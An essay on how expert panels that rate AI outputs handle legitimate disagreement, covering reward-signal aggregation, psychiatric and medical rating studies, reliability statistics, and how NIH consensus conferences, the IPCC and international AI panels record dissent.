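# Designing expert panels to supervise AI on questions where experts reasonably disagree

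## How expert judgment becomes a training signal for AI

AI developers use human judgments to teach a model which answers to give and to check afterwards whether it gives them. On specialist subjects such as medicine, these judgments come from an expert panel, a group of people with relevant training who judge the same questions or the same AI outputs. Panels are small, commonly two or three experts per answer, and their members often disagree. Sometimes one of them has made a mistake. But panels also face contested normative questions, meaning questions about what ought to be done that competent experts answer differently, and experts may disagree on these without anyone being mistaken. Training still needs a number, which developers usually get by averaging the scores or taking the majority. Medical bodies, religious councils and other institutions face the same difficulty and have developed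 other procedures for handling it.

### A case that divides psychiatrists

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have been hurting themselves. The chatbot replies with sympathy and suggests talking to a professional, but does not mention that it is an AI. Psychiatrists disagree about whether that reply is good enough.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about self-harm, psychosis, addiction and other conditions. After practising together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight scales, one of which covered boundaries and disclaimers. On that scale, Expert A accepted replies that did not pose as therapy and pointed to professional help. Expert C gave high marks only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that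 it was an AI and not a professional, reasoning that it cannot know how isolated a user is or whom they might consult. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Expert A gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues consider both standards defensible within psychiatric practice. The wording of the scale may have widened the gap, since level 4 requires a "clear role statement" but does not specify whether a referral counts as one.

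Experts also disagree about the related question of how directive the chatbot should be. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe reply could be so cold that the person closes the chat and never tries again. Given those priorities, one psychiatrist might want the crisis line in the first sentence, while another might want the chatbot to ask a question and keep the person talking. Replies about suicide and self-harm produced some of the widest disagreement in the study. Jafari and colleagues tentatively attribute this to different tolerances for risk and different views on directiveness.

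Legitimate disagreement is disagreement that remains when experts share the facts and reason competently, because their standards or values differ. Ratings in a spreadsheet don't distinguish it from other kinds of disagreement. When one expert gives a 4 and another gives a 2, one of them may have clicked the wrong star, or they may have pictured different people, such as a teenager with nobody to turn to and an adult already in treatment. Expert B described this second problem to the interviewers: "I might imagine a different person than you do." A second look corrects the misclick, and a fuller description of the user would help experts who had pictured different people agree. Neither remedy would be likely to resolve the disagreement between Experts A and C, who differ over what a chatbot owes to everyone who writes to it.

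Researchers working on language data use a related term, human label variation. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish it from annotation error, which can result from, for example, sloppiness, a misread instruction or a faulty interface. They cite an analysis of two datasets of human preferences in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. Their category is broader than legitimate disagreement because it also includes ambiguity in the task itself, some of which better information could remove.

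### From ratings to a reward signal

A developer has a model write several replies to the same message. Experts score each reply or pick the better of two. An aggregation rule, such as the mean, the majority or a threshold of votes, then combines their judgments into one label.

No panel can keep up with the number of replies that a model writes during training. The developer therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the score that an output deserves. Where the experts made comparisons, the usual formula ties the chance that an expert prefers reply A to reply B to the gap between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

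P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives near certainty. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the main model writes replies and the reward model scores them. The training procedure uses these scores as the reward signal, adjusting the main model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they start from the same labels.

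Suppose three psychiatrists compare two replies to a user who mentions self-harm. Reply A gives the crisis line at once, and reply B asks a question first. Two of the psychiatrists prefer A. If the developer records only the majority verdict, the label is the same as it would be after a unanimous vote, and training pushes the reward model's scores for the two replies as far apart as the rest of the data allow. A soft label instead records the share of experts who prefer each reply, here 0.67 for A. The best-fitting gap between the scores is then the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, at which the reward model predicts that one expert in three will prefer B. The disagreement may still be lost in the next step, because a model trained to get the highest score will tend towards reply A.

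Averaging ratings loses the split in a different way, by producing a rating that neither expert thought fit the reply. Expert A's 4 and Expert C's 2 average to 3, which on the scale that Jafari and colleagues used means a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still mildly over-directive.

Developers can also ask experts to write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading outputs, instead of giving verdicts on the outputs directly. A grader, usually another language model, checks each output against the criteria and adds up the points. Developers can use the total as a reward signal in training, or as an evaluation, which measures how a model behaves without training it.

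### Where the split disappears

Disagreement among experts is most visibly lost when their votes are counted, but it can also be lost earlier, in the choice of scale. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026), three experts rated 267 replies from a mental-health support model on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers then measured agreement on only two categories, inadequate (1 or 2) and adequate or better (3 to 5). They drew the line there because a reply must reach a minimum level of safety before anyone deploys it. Under this rule, ratings of 3 and 5 count as agreement even though they are further apart than 2 and 3, which count as disagreement.

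Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, describe a panel's voting in unusual detail. They were checking VERA-MH, a test that the mental health company Spring Health developed to assess how chatbots handle suicide risk. Three clinicians independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions, for 450 items in total. All three agreed on 336 items. They split two to one on 113, and the majority rating became the "consensus". On the remaining item, all three ratings differed, and the researchers used the psychologist's. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common pairing was "Best Practice" against "High Potential for Harm", the two ends of the scale.

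Bentley and colleagues then measured an AI judge against these consensus labels. This counted the judge as wrong whenever it sided with an outvoted clinician, although they also reported how well it agreed with individual clinicians. They treat the sharpest splits as a reason to clarify the rubric. That may be right for some items, but a developer cannot identify those items from the consensus labels alone.

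Many datasets don't record disagreement between annotators. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public preference datasets either use one annotator per example or merge several annotators' labels into one. HelpSteer2 was first released with only the mean of five people's scores, and the individual scores were added later.

### How OpenAI built HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how models answer health questions, in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the test involved 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries and contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 rubric criteria. Some of the conversations were generated by AI, and others came from people trying to make models fail. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with each criterion weighted between −10 and +10. A grader model checks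 whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, illustrates this with a woman who is afraid of needles and whose doctor wants her to start insulin. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for sending her back to her doctor about doses. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being needlessly technical. A reply that ignored her fear and was too technical, but otherwise met the criteria, would score (5 + 7 + 4 − 2) out of 22 possible points, or 0.64. The weights contain value judgments. A physician who cared more about calming a frightened patient than about monitoring instructions might have swapped the 6 and the 7, and nobody could infer that preference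 from the final score.

OpenAI also built a narrower version, HealthBench Consensus, which covers 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria, chosen because physicians strongly agreed on them. Models score far higher on it. OpenAI reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 67.2% on the full test and 95.7% on the consensus version, while the older GPT-4o scored 32.0% and 88.7%. The full test requires much more detail, so contested criteria cannot explain the whole difference between the two tests. Still, scores on the criteria that physicians agree on differ much less between a strong model and a weaker one.

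Physicians who agree on a criterion can still disagree about whether a reply meets it. To check the grader, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on particular replies under the 34 criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed these 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. In 94.1% of cases, only two physicians gave a verdict, so most disagreements were ties. Borgohain and Mariathas argue for keeping the full distribution of verdicts, which would let a developer tell a model that made a mistake from one that agreed with the minority physician.

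### How developers use panels now

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) concerns users who show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians, from a network of nearly 300, helped by writing ideal answers, analysing replies, rating their safety or advising on the general approach. OpenAI described desired and undesired behaviour in detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, and used them to train the model and track its performance. Automated graders do much of the measuring. Their main measure in OpenAI's accompanying technical report is "not_unsafe", a check that a reply contains nothing the company's policy forbids. Any reservations a psychiatrist had are therefore first turned into policy and then reduced by a grader to a yes or a no.

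Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 replies directly and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI does not explain in its announcement how it counted replies on which the experts disagreed. If they disagreed about equally often on both models, the comparison may still hold, but the absolute number of undesired replies would depend on how OpenAI counted those cases.

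OpenAI has since expanded its use of panels. In April 2026 it released a test for clinicians' work, and OpenMFM's review, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), notes that three or more physicians adjudicated every example over three phases. Adjudication makes a test cleaner, but it can also settle disputes before outsiders see them. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described how psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when ChatGPT should keep short notes about earlier warning signs, and for how long. The announcement reports large gains in safe responses but no agreement rates. By June, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and the company was turning their feedback into rubrics and other criteria. In September, OpenAI followed its earlier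 work on mental health with a public test, presented in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). More than 80 licensed experts helped develop the test, which covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies.

Google researchers have tried to reduce disagreement by changing how questions are asked. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes replacing rating scales with many narrow yes-or-no questions, after which raters agreed more. Three medical experts decided by majority vote which questions were relevant to a given reply. Narrow questions probably reduce careless disagreement, but they can also move a dispute to the earlier stage of choosing the questions.

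### Reading the reliability statistics

An agreement rate of 71% is hard to interpret alone, because experts who guessed would also agree some of the time. Statistics of inter-rater reliability measure how far different raters give the same item the same score, and some of them correct for chance. Krippendorff's alpha is one of these:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

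Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. For example, two experts might each label the same ten replies safe or unsafe and agree on eight.

| Set of replies | Both say safe | Both say unsafe | Split | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.62 |
| Nearly all safe | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | −0.06 |

In the second set, 18 of the 20 labels are "safe", so two labels drawn at random would differ only 19% of the time. The experts differed 20% of the time, slightly worse than chance. OpenAI's 71% to 77% agreement could therefore mean moderate reliability or very little, depending on how many replies the clinicians found undesirable. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 is good and 0.67 is the lowest acceptable. The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study reached 0.77 and disagreed on a quarter of the items.

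With numerical ratings, alpha also accounts for the size of each gap between scores, and it can fall well below zero. If Expert A gives every reply a 4 and Expert C gives every reply a 2, alpha is negative because their scores for the same reply always differ by two points, while scores drawn at random from the whole pile are often identical. Jafari and colleagues found an alpha of −0.203 on the disclaimer scale. A steady difference in strictness is enough to produce a negative alpha, so a negative value does not prove that experts rank replies in opposite orders.

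The intraclass correlation, or ICC, estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies. Pooling all their scales, Jafari and colleagues found an ICC of 0.269, so about 27% of the variation reflected the replies and the rest reflected the raters and measurement error. Values below 0.40 count as poor, 0.40 to 0.59 as fair, 0.60 to 0.74 as good, and anything higher as excellent. The result depends on which version of the ICC is used. If one expert scores four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, they rank the replies identically, but the second is consistently stricter. A version that ignores constant differences in strictness gives 1.0, while one that counts them as disagreement gives 0.77. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) treats constant strictness as a bias that calibration can correct, and poor agreement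 on ranking as true unreliability. On a contested question, it may be wrong to treat strictness as bias, because it can reflect a considered standard, as Expert C's strictness about disclaimers did.

Averaging raises reliability, but the gain is easily mistaken for greater agreement among raters. The reliability of the mean of k raters is k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC). With three raters, an ICC of 0.269 rises to 0.525, the figure Jafari and colleagues report for their averaged scores. Ten similar raters would raise it to 0.79, in the excellent band, while disagreeing with one another as much as before. This would mean that another ten experts from the same pool would arrive at nearly the same average.

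### Four ways to handle a divided panel

Institutions that regularly put contested questions to experts handle disagreement in four main ways. Medical consensus conferences and scientific assessment panels seek one statement that all their members can accept. Islamic juristic councils and Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, rule by majority and record the dissent. A Jewish law committee lets several different rulings stand. The RAND/UCLA method, a procedure for rating whether medical treatments are appropriate, gives no verdict when the experts disagree.

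## Seeking one agreed statement: medical consensus conferences and scientific assessment panels

### The case for agreement

People usually consult experts because they have to act. A doctor must advise a patient, and a government must decide whether to regulate a technology. If the experts only list their differing opinions, the person who asked has to choose among them while knowing less than any of them. An agreed statement is needed even more when several governments must act together. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) describes expert consensus as a critical component of cooperation on new technologies.

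Requiring agreement may also improve the reasoning. Under majority rule, members can stop listening once they have enough votes. When everyone must accept the text, one member with a good objection can delay it until someone answers, and the others have to find reasons that persuade people with different training. *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes, and then criticises, a view of science that fits this argument, in which the same evidence should lead disciplined minds to the same conclusion. On this view, a panel that fails to agree may have stopped too early or let in personal or cultural biases.

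Agreement alone proves little, since people can also agree because they share a prejudice. De Pryck and Hulme discuss the philosopher Boaz Miller's three conditions for treating agreement as a sign of knowledge: members must share standards of evidence and basic concepts, different lines of evidence must seem to converge, and members must come from varied social backgrounds. Shared standards are the hardest condition to meet on contested normative questions, because legitimate disagreement arises from differences in standards. A panel can still produce an agreed text on such a question, but the text may be a compromise that members accept for different reasons. Such a compromise can still be useful. For example, psychiatrists who disagree about disclaimers could probably all accept a rule that a chatbot must never claim to be a therapist.

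### How an NIH consensus conference worked

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main medical research agency, began holding consensus conferences in 1977. *Consensus Development at NIH* (Jacoby, 1993) traces the idea to the "Science Court", a 1970s proposal to settle disputed scientific claims in a hearing where advocates for each side would cross-examine each other before impartial judges. NIH kept the impartial judges but dropped the cross-examination.

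Preparation took 12 to 15 months. A planning committee of NIH staff and outside researchers wrote the questions and nominated the speakers and the panel. According to the NIH guide for organisers, panels had 9 to 16 members, and 12 or 13 worked well. Members could not work for the federal health department, have a financial or career interest in the topic, or advocate a position on it. They included researchers, practising doctors, statisticians and representatives of the public. They received travel costs but no fee. About a month before the conference, they met for a day to go through the speakers' abstracts and, in the programme's later years, a systematic review of the literature from another federal agency.

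The conference lasted three days. For the first day and a half, invited experts presented evidence in public and took questions from the panel and the audience. On the second afternoon the panel began writing its statement in private, working into the evening. The chair read the draft aloud on the third morning, and anyone in the hall could comment. The panel then spent about three hours revising the text in private and presented it to the press the same day. NIH aimed to post the final version, with further corrections, within four to eight weeks.

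NIH told panels to try for consensus on every question and to draw clear conclusions whenever feasible. If they could not agree, they were allowed to include minority or alternative views. In 1990 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reviewed the programme at NIH's request and recommended stricter rules. Each panel should agree on a working definition of consensus before deliberating and print it in its statement. The statement should also include well-reasoned minority opinions, or say that there were none, and list the points that the panel could not judge because there was too little evidence.

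These details determine what a reader can learn from the word "consensus". It may mean that every member believes the statement, that every member is willing to accept it, or that the objectors gave in from exhaustion. It also matters that a panel notes when there were no minority opinions, because otherwise a reader of a statement without dissent cannot tell whether everyone agreed or the panel left the dissent out.

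NIH followed part of this advice. By 1997 it offered every panel that could not reach consensus the chance to publish a minority statement. Panels had published one at only two of the previous 102 conferences.

### Mammograms for women in their forties

By the 1990s, randomised trials had shown that regular mammograms cut deaths from breast cancer by about a third among women aged 50 to 69. The results for women in their forties were less clear, and in 1993 the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, stopped recommending routine screening for them. Swedish researchers then reported longer follow-up of their trials. The institute's director, Richard Klausner, asked for a consensus conference, and in January 1997 a panel heard 32 experts in front of an audience of 1,100.

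The Cancer Letter's *Mammography Screening For Ages 40-49 Not Supported By Data, NIH Panel Says* (1997) reports that the NIH panel finished its draft at 3:15 in the morning. At nine, the chair, epidemiologist Leon Gordis, read it out. The panel concluded that the data did not justify a single recommendation for all women in their forties and that each woman should decide for herself. CancerNetwork's *NIH Consensus Development Statement Sparks Rancor* described the decision as unanimous. Before Gordis finished, people were standing about ten deep at the microphones, and they questioned the panel for an hour and a half.

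Most of the anger concerned the panel's account of the evidence. Researchers from Gothenburg had reported 44% fewer breast cancer deaths among women invited for screening in their forties, and researchers from Malmö had reported 36% fewer. The draft mentioned only "some studies" with fewer deaths after ten years and added that other factors might explain the difference. Daniel Kopans, who directed breast imaging at Massachusetts General Hospital, told the panel that releasing the document uncorrected would be fraudulent. Donald Berry, the panel's only statistician, answered that the panel had ignored nothing and that the new data barely changed the combined analysis of all the trials.

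The criticism from Ingvar Andersson, who led the Malmö trial, is harder to attribute to enthusiasm for screening. Andersson had calculated that 625 women would need repeated screening to extend one life, and thought the balance of cost and benefit was unfavourable, but still told the panel that its account of the trials did not properly reflect the state of knowledge. Klausner (1997) took a similar position two weeks later in Senate testimony, *Mammography Screening for Women Ages 40-49*, agreeing that each woman should decide but objecting that the draft played down the benefits and overstated the risks.

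CancerNetwork reported that the panel's revised text acknowledged a growing trend in favour of mammography with longer follow-up. The Cancer Letter judged that the changes left the tone and conclusions much the same.

The Cancer Letter's account of the conference quoted two physicians on the panel who favoured annual mammograms for most or all women in their forties. They could support the panel's text while giving their own patients firmer advice. In the weeks after the conference, two members, the radiologist Daniel Sullivan and the obstetrician and gynaecologist Ruthann Zern, decided that they could not fully accept the statement after all. NIH's *Breast Cancer Screening for Women Ages 40–49* (1997) prints their minority report after the majority's conclusions.

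The published record does not explain one change in the panel's membership. The Cancer Letter listed 13 members in January, including Jeanne Petrek, a breast cancer surgeon who had publicly supported annual screening. The final statement lists 12, without Petrek, and NIH does not mention the change in its foreword.

| Point | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in breast cancer deaths | 16% after about ten years (plausible range 2% to 28%), but screening after age 50 may explain some of it | 17%, statistically significant, and probably an underestimate |
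| False alarms | Up to 3 in 10 women screened annually from age 40 have an abnormal result within a decade | A real risk, but only slightly greater than for women in their fifties |
| Early growths confined to the milk ducts | Some may never become invasive, so finding them risks needless treatment | Finding them is a goal of screening and a benefit |
| Recommendation | None for the whole age group; each woman decides | Actively encourage routine screening; each woman may refuse |

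The two sides' estimates of the fall in deaths differ by one percentage point. They disagreed partly about what the trials could prove. Many of the women had joined in their late forties and continued screening after 50, so the panel's majority doubted that the mammograms before 50 had saved the lives. A trial that confined screening to women in their forties could help settle that question.

The rest of the dispute was about what standard a recommendation should meet, which no trial can settle. The majority distinguished between deciding for oneself or a relative, advising a patient, and recommending something to a whole population. They wanted the strongest evidence for population-wide recommendations, because these ask healthy people to undergo a procedure. A doctor could therefore reasonably recommend a mammogram to a patient while believing that the evidence did not support recommending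 it to everyone. Sullivan and Zern rejected this distinction. They wrote that if they thought a recommendation was right for a 45-year-old in their own family, they would make it to 45-year-old women in general.

People also weighed the same small benefit differently. The majority estimated that about 2,500 women would need regular screening to extend one life. Klausner told the Senate that a 15% reduction would lower a woman's chance of dying from a breast cancer that developed in her forties from about 1 in 190 to 1 in 220. He told The Cancer Letter that the benefit was small and that each woman should decide for herself how much it was worth. Ellen Sigal, a member of the National Cancer Institute's advisory board, would rather have had many more false alarms than one missed cancer.

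The panel's agreement did not give everyone the usable answer that consensus is meant to provide. John Glick, who directed the University of Pennsylvania's cancer centre, complained that the statement did not help physicians in the field. Ellen Stovall, who led a coalition of cancer survivors, thought the panel had made no recommendation. Fran Visco of the National Breast Cancer Coalition replied that, given the data, it was perfectly acceptable to leave the decision to women and their doctors. The two sides of the panel agreed on some practical points, including that insurers should pay for mammograms for women in their forties who chose to have them.

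The minority report gave doctors who favoured screening a reasoned position to cite. In 1999 the gynaecological oncologist David Moore endorsed it, as OncoTherapy Network reported, arguing that nobody should consider a 17% reduction in deaths trivial. The majority's advice is no longer current, as in 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that issues screening guidelines, recommended mammograms every two years from age 40.

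### What the format encouraged, and why NIH ended it

Some of the trouble in 1997 came from the timetable. Barbara Rimer, who chaired the National Cancer Institute's advisory board, doubted in The Cancer Letter that anyone could digest so much new data and write a report on it overnight. Working as a group made this harder.

Jacoby had identified a related weakness four years earlier. Speakers presented their results as they would at a scientific meeting, and nobody had the job of challenging them. The panel therefore had to sort out conflicting evidence itself, with little time. Such a panel may write down what everyone already accepts and leave out the controversial points that prompted the conference. Jacoby's example is a 1992 conference on removing the gallbladder by keyhole surgery. The panel endorsed the operation as largely safe when done by a competent surgeon, but did not tell patients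 how to find one while the technique was still new and spreading fast.

Jacoby praises the 1983 conference on liver transplants, for which NIH circulated a careful analysis of the evidence well in advance and both sides were well represented. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, needed guidance on whether to pay for transplants, and soon afterwards decided to do so. This is only one case, but it suggests that panel members are more likely to test each other's reasons when somebody has prepared the opposing arguments for them.

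NIH retired the programme in 2013, after more than 160 statements. NIH's *Previous Conference Statements* lists a conference on diagnosing diabetes in pregnancy, held that March, as the most recent. NIH's *Consensus Development Program* attributes the closure to competition from other organisations that reviewed medical evidence. There were few in 1977, but by 2013 there were many, including the Preventive Services Task Force and the Cochrane Collaboration. NIH did not give disputes such as the one over mammography as a reason. It replaced the conferences with a programme that identifies gaps in research.

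### The IPCC's rules for views that do not fit

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, works over years instead of days and has more detailed rules for disagreement. In the foreword to part of its first assessment, in 1990, John Houghton wrote that the authors had not been able to accommodate a minority of opinions, but that peer review had helped to ensure "a high degree of consensus". Readers can't tell from that sentence what the minority thought.

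Under the more demanding procedures in IPCC (2013), lead authors, who write the chapters, must identify differing views that have significant scientific or technical support and give the arguments for them. They must also record views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus but that are "nonetheless scientifically or technically valid". Each chapter has two to four review editors, who did not write it and who check that it reflects genuine controversies. If significant scientific differences remain, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them.

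A separate rule covers the meetings at which governments endorse the reports. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole but go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Under Principle 10 of the IPCC rules, participants must use their best endeavours to reach consensus. If they fail, they explain their differing views and, on request, have them recorded. Scientific differences go into the document where appropriate, and differences about policy or procedure go into the record of the meeting. IPCC chair Jim Skea put the rule under the heading "consensus may not always be possible" in 2025 meeting slides published by ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists.

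The IPCC has a procedure for disputes over whether a published report contains a mistake. If the original authors, the current officials and an independent committee cannot agree on a correction, the chair publishes a "Contested Erratum". This notice reports the alleged error and explains that the dispute must wait for a later assessment.

Authors also grade their findings. Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance note on uncertainty, they should rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is robust when several independent, high-quality lines of research support the finding. Authors then use both ratings to judge their confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high. No fixed formula determines the confidence level, but more evidence and more agreement should both raise it. Where authors can estimate a probability, they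 add a term such as "likely", which means at least 66%, or "very likely", which means at least 90%.

| | Limited evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Low agreement** | Few studies, and they conflict: lowest confidence | Many good studies that experts interpret differently |
| **High agreement** | Few studies, but they point the same way | Many good studies that point the same way: highest confidence |

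The scale lets authors who disagree about a finding agree on how uncertain it is. De Pryck and Hulme give the example of the IPCC's 2021 report, which expresses low confidence in estimates of how much thawing permafrost will add to warming through the carbon cycle. An author who expects a large effect and one who expects a small effect can both accept that description. Authors who disagree can also agree on a range. For years the IPCC estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, which gave the policy debate a common reference point.

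An AI developer who borrowed the scale would need to change it. "Agreement" on the scale means agreement in the published research, not among the panel's votes. A single rating of "medium confidence" might also mean either that few studies exist or that experts dispute many good ones. On a contested normative question, the evidence rating may have little to measure. Robust evidence about how users react to disclaimers would not be enough for Experts A and C to determine what a chatbot owes to an isolated user.

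The procedures for the Summary for Policymakers allow formal minority reports, but De Pryck and Hulme note that dissenters rarely use them. They also describe a dispute over the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise. The chapter's authors had discounted new and still uncertain research on how ice sheets move, and the climate scientist James Hansen argued that the need for consensus had made the projections too conservative. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments now needed a full exploration of the uncertainty, including unlikely but severe outcomes, more than they needed consensus.

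### Two international panels on AI

The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI both follow the IPCC in assessing research without recommending policies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the first and co-chairs the second. The two use different procedures to handle disagreement.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules written for the first edition of the Safety Report. The chair and secretariat try to bring an advisory panel of national nominees to consensus. If they fail, the chair makes the final decision on the substance. Panel members who still disagree after seeing a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, updated in July 2025, still presents these rules.

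The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), states that contributors "differ on some points" and that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor or of the chair. Its table of contents has no section for dissent, but the report does describe disagreement in the wider field. For example, it reports that some economists expect new work to offset job losses, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages.

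Readers learn much more from the report about disagreement among economists than about disagreement among its own contributors. One reason may be that the writers deal with objections by redrafting. Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* reports that Irish participants objected to the treatment of human rights in early drafts of the first edition and that the writers addressed this in later versions. If the new wording satisfied the objectors, there was no dissent left to record, but readers of the published text cannot tell whether it did or whether the objectors gave way.

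According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created its panel in August 2025 by a resolution adopted by consensus. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents a "broad consensus", and the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. This disclaimer applies equally to every sentence, so a policymaker cannot tell from it alone whether all 40 members accept a particular warning about AI agents or ten of them dispute it. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), so the panel has time to add more detail.

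Under a proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), an advisory council would have approved the UN panel's final report by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if necessary. The Initiative also mentioned notes of dissenting opinions. It acknowledged that a voting rule might depart from IPCC practice but argued that an AI panel would deal with issues well beyond the scope of a traditional scientific body.

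| Body | If members cannot agree | What readers can learn about dissent |
|---|---|---|
| NIH conferences | Dissenters may write a minority report | Names and reasons, on the rare occasions when members used the option |
| IPCC | Authors record valid views that do not fit; governments may have objections recorded | The state of agreement in the research, finding by finding |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair decides; advisers may add a footnote or appendix | Disputes in the wider field, and any objections that advisers asked to have noted |
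| UN panel on AI | The report needs only broad consensus | A general disclaimer, and any disputes that the panel describes in the text |

### Does consensus mask disagreement?

De Pryck and Hulme summarise an argument by John Beatty and Alfred Moore that requiring experts to agree can push them into agreeing too early to protect the group's authority. The 1997 draft fits that description fairly well. Thirteen people accepted the text at three in the morning, and within weeks at least two of them found they did not fully believe it.

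Defenders can reply that a joint statement gives the position a group accepts, which the philosopher Margaret Gilbert distinguishes from what each member personally believes. On this account, the two panel physicians who favoured annual mammograms were not dishonest in supporting a text that left the choice to each woman. The reply works only if readers understand what kind of agreement the statement represents, which is why the Institute of Medicine wanted panels to print their definition of consensus. A developer who takes a group's text as a record of what each expert thinks will overestimate how much the experts agree.

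A second reply is that panels can publish dissent alongside the consensus. In a good minority report, the dissenters state exactly what they reject. In *Minority Statement*, Schachman and Yamamoto (1991) refused to support a US panel's report on misconduct in science. They objected, among other things, that its category of "other misconduct" blurred the line between misconduct and questionable practices. Readers could then see which definition was in dispute and why.

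Experts seldom use this option, however. NIH panels had done so twice in 102 conferences before the mammography case, and the IPCC's governments and authors rarely do. Most panels may really agree, but writing a minority report also takes effort and may damage relations with colleagues, so the lack of one is weak evidence of agreement. De Pryck and Hulme consider the argument that the IPCC should help dissenters write such reports as well as permit them. A small expert panel could easily do this by asking every member, before and after discussion, which parts of the text they would change if they were writing alone.

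Miriam Solomon, a philosopher of medicine, makes another criticism of the NIH conferences. She argues that they usually took place after researchers had largely settled the question, and so mainly served to spread the conclusion among practising doctors. Jacoby's examples support this. NIH held its conference on CAT scanning in 1981, when hospitals already used the scanners widely, and its conferences on breast cancer in 1979 and 1980 considered operations that clinicians had already abandoned. One can reply that spreading settled knowledge is worth doing. This reply is strong for AI training, since a model that reliably gave the advice on which doctors already agree would help many users. But making it means conceding that a search for consensus works best on questions that are no longer contested.

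Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher of science, asks whether consensus conferences narrow the range of opinion enough. Stegenga argues that they can consider all the available evidence and judge it by several criteria, but that they less easily bring experts' assessments together. De Pryck and Hulme cite an experiment with a similar lesson, in which groups of similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from the same data. If another panel could easily have agreed on something else, a panel's unanimity partly reflects who its members were.

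Consensus can also make an institution fragile. De Pryck and Hulme observe that if the IPCC's authority depends on scientists speaking with one voice, a critic needs only one credible dissenter to damage it. They also describe the opposing argument, associated with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, that officially publishing minority views can strengthen authority by showing that the procedure was fair. Later experiments bear on whether readers respond this way. People often accept decisions from courts and parliaments that were not unanimous, but the comparison is limited because a court has to decide the case before it, whereas a scientific panel can report that the matter is unsettled.

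De Pryck and Hulme expect the problem to grow as the IPCC moves from physical science towards policies and explicitly value-based forms of knowledge. They suggest that voting, structured surveys of experts and minority reports may be the only way for the IPCC to stay authoritative and relevant. Their argument applies more strongly to expert panels that supervise AI, because another decade of measurements might settle a dispute about ice sheets, but Experts A and C can't expect measurements to settle their dispute about disclaimers.

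### Labelling only what the panel agreed

For AI, seeking consensus implies training and testing only on items that every expert on the panel labels the same way. These items get a weight of 1 and all others get a weight of 0, so disputed items affect neither the reward signal nor the evaluation. OpenAI's HealthBench Consensus, which has 34 agreed criteria, applies a looser version of this rule. The strict rule would drop a quarter of the items rated by Bentley and colleagues' three clinicians, including all those on which the clinicians disagreed most.

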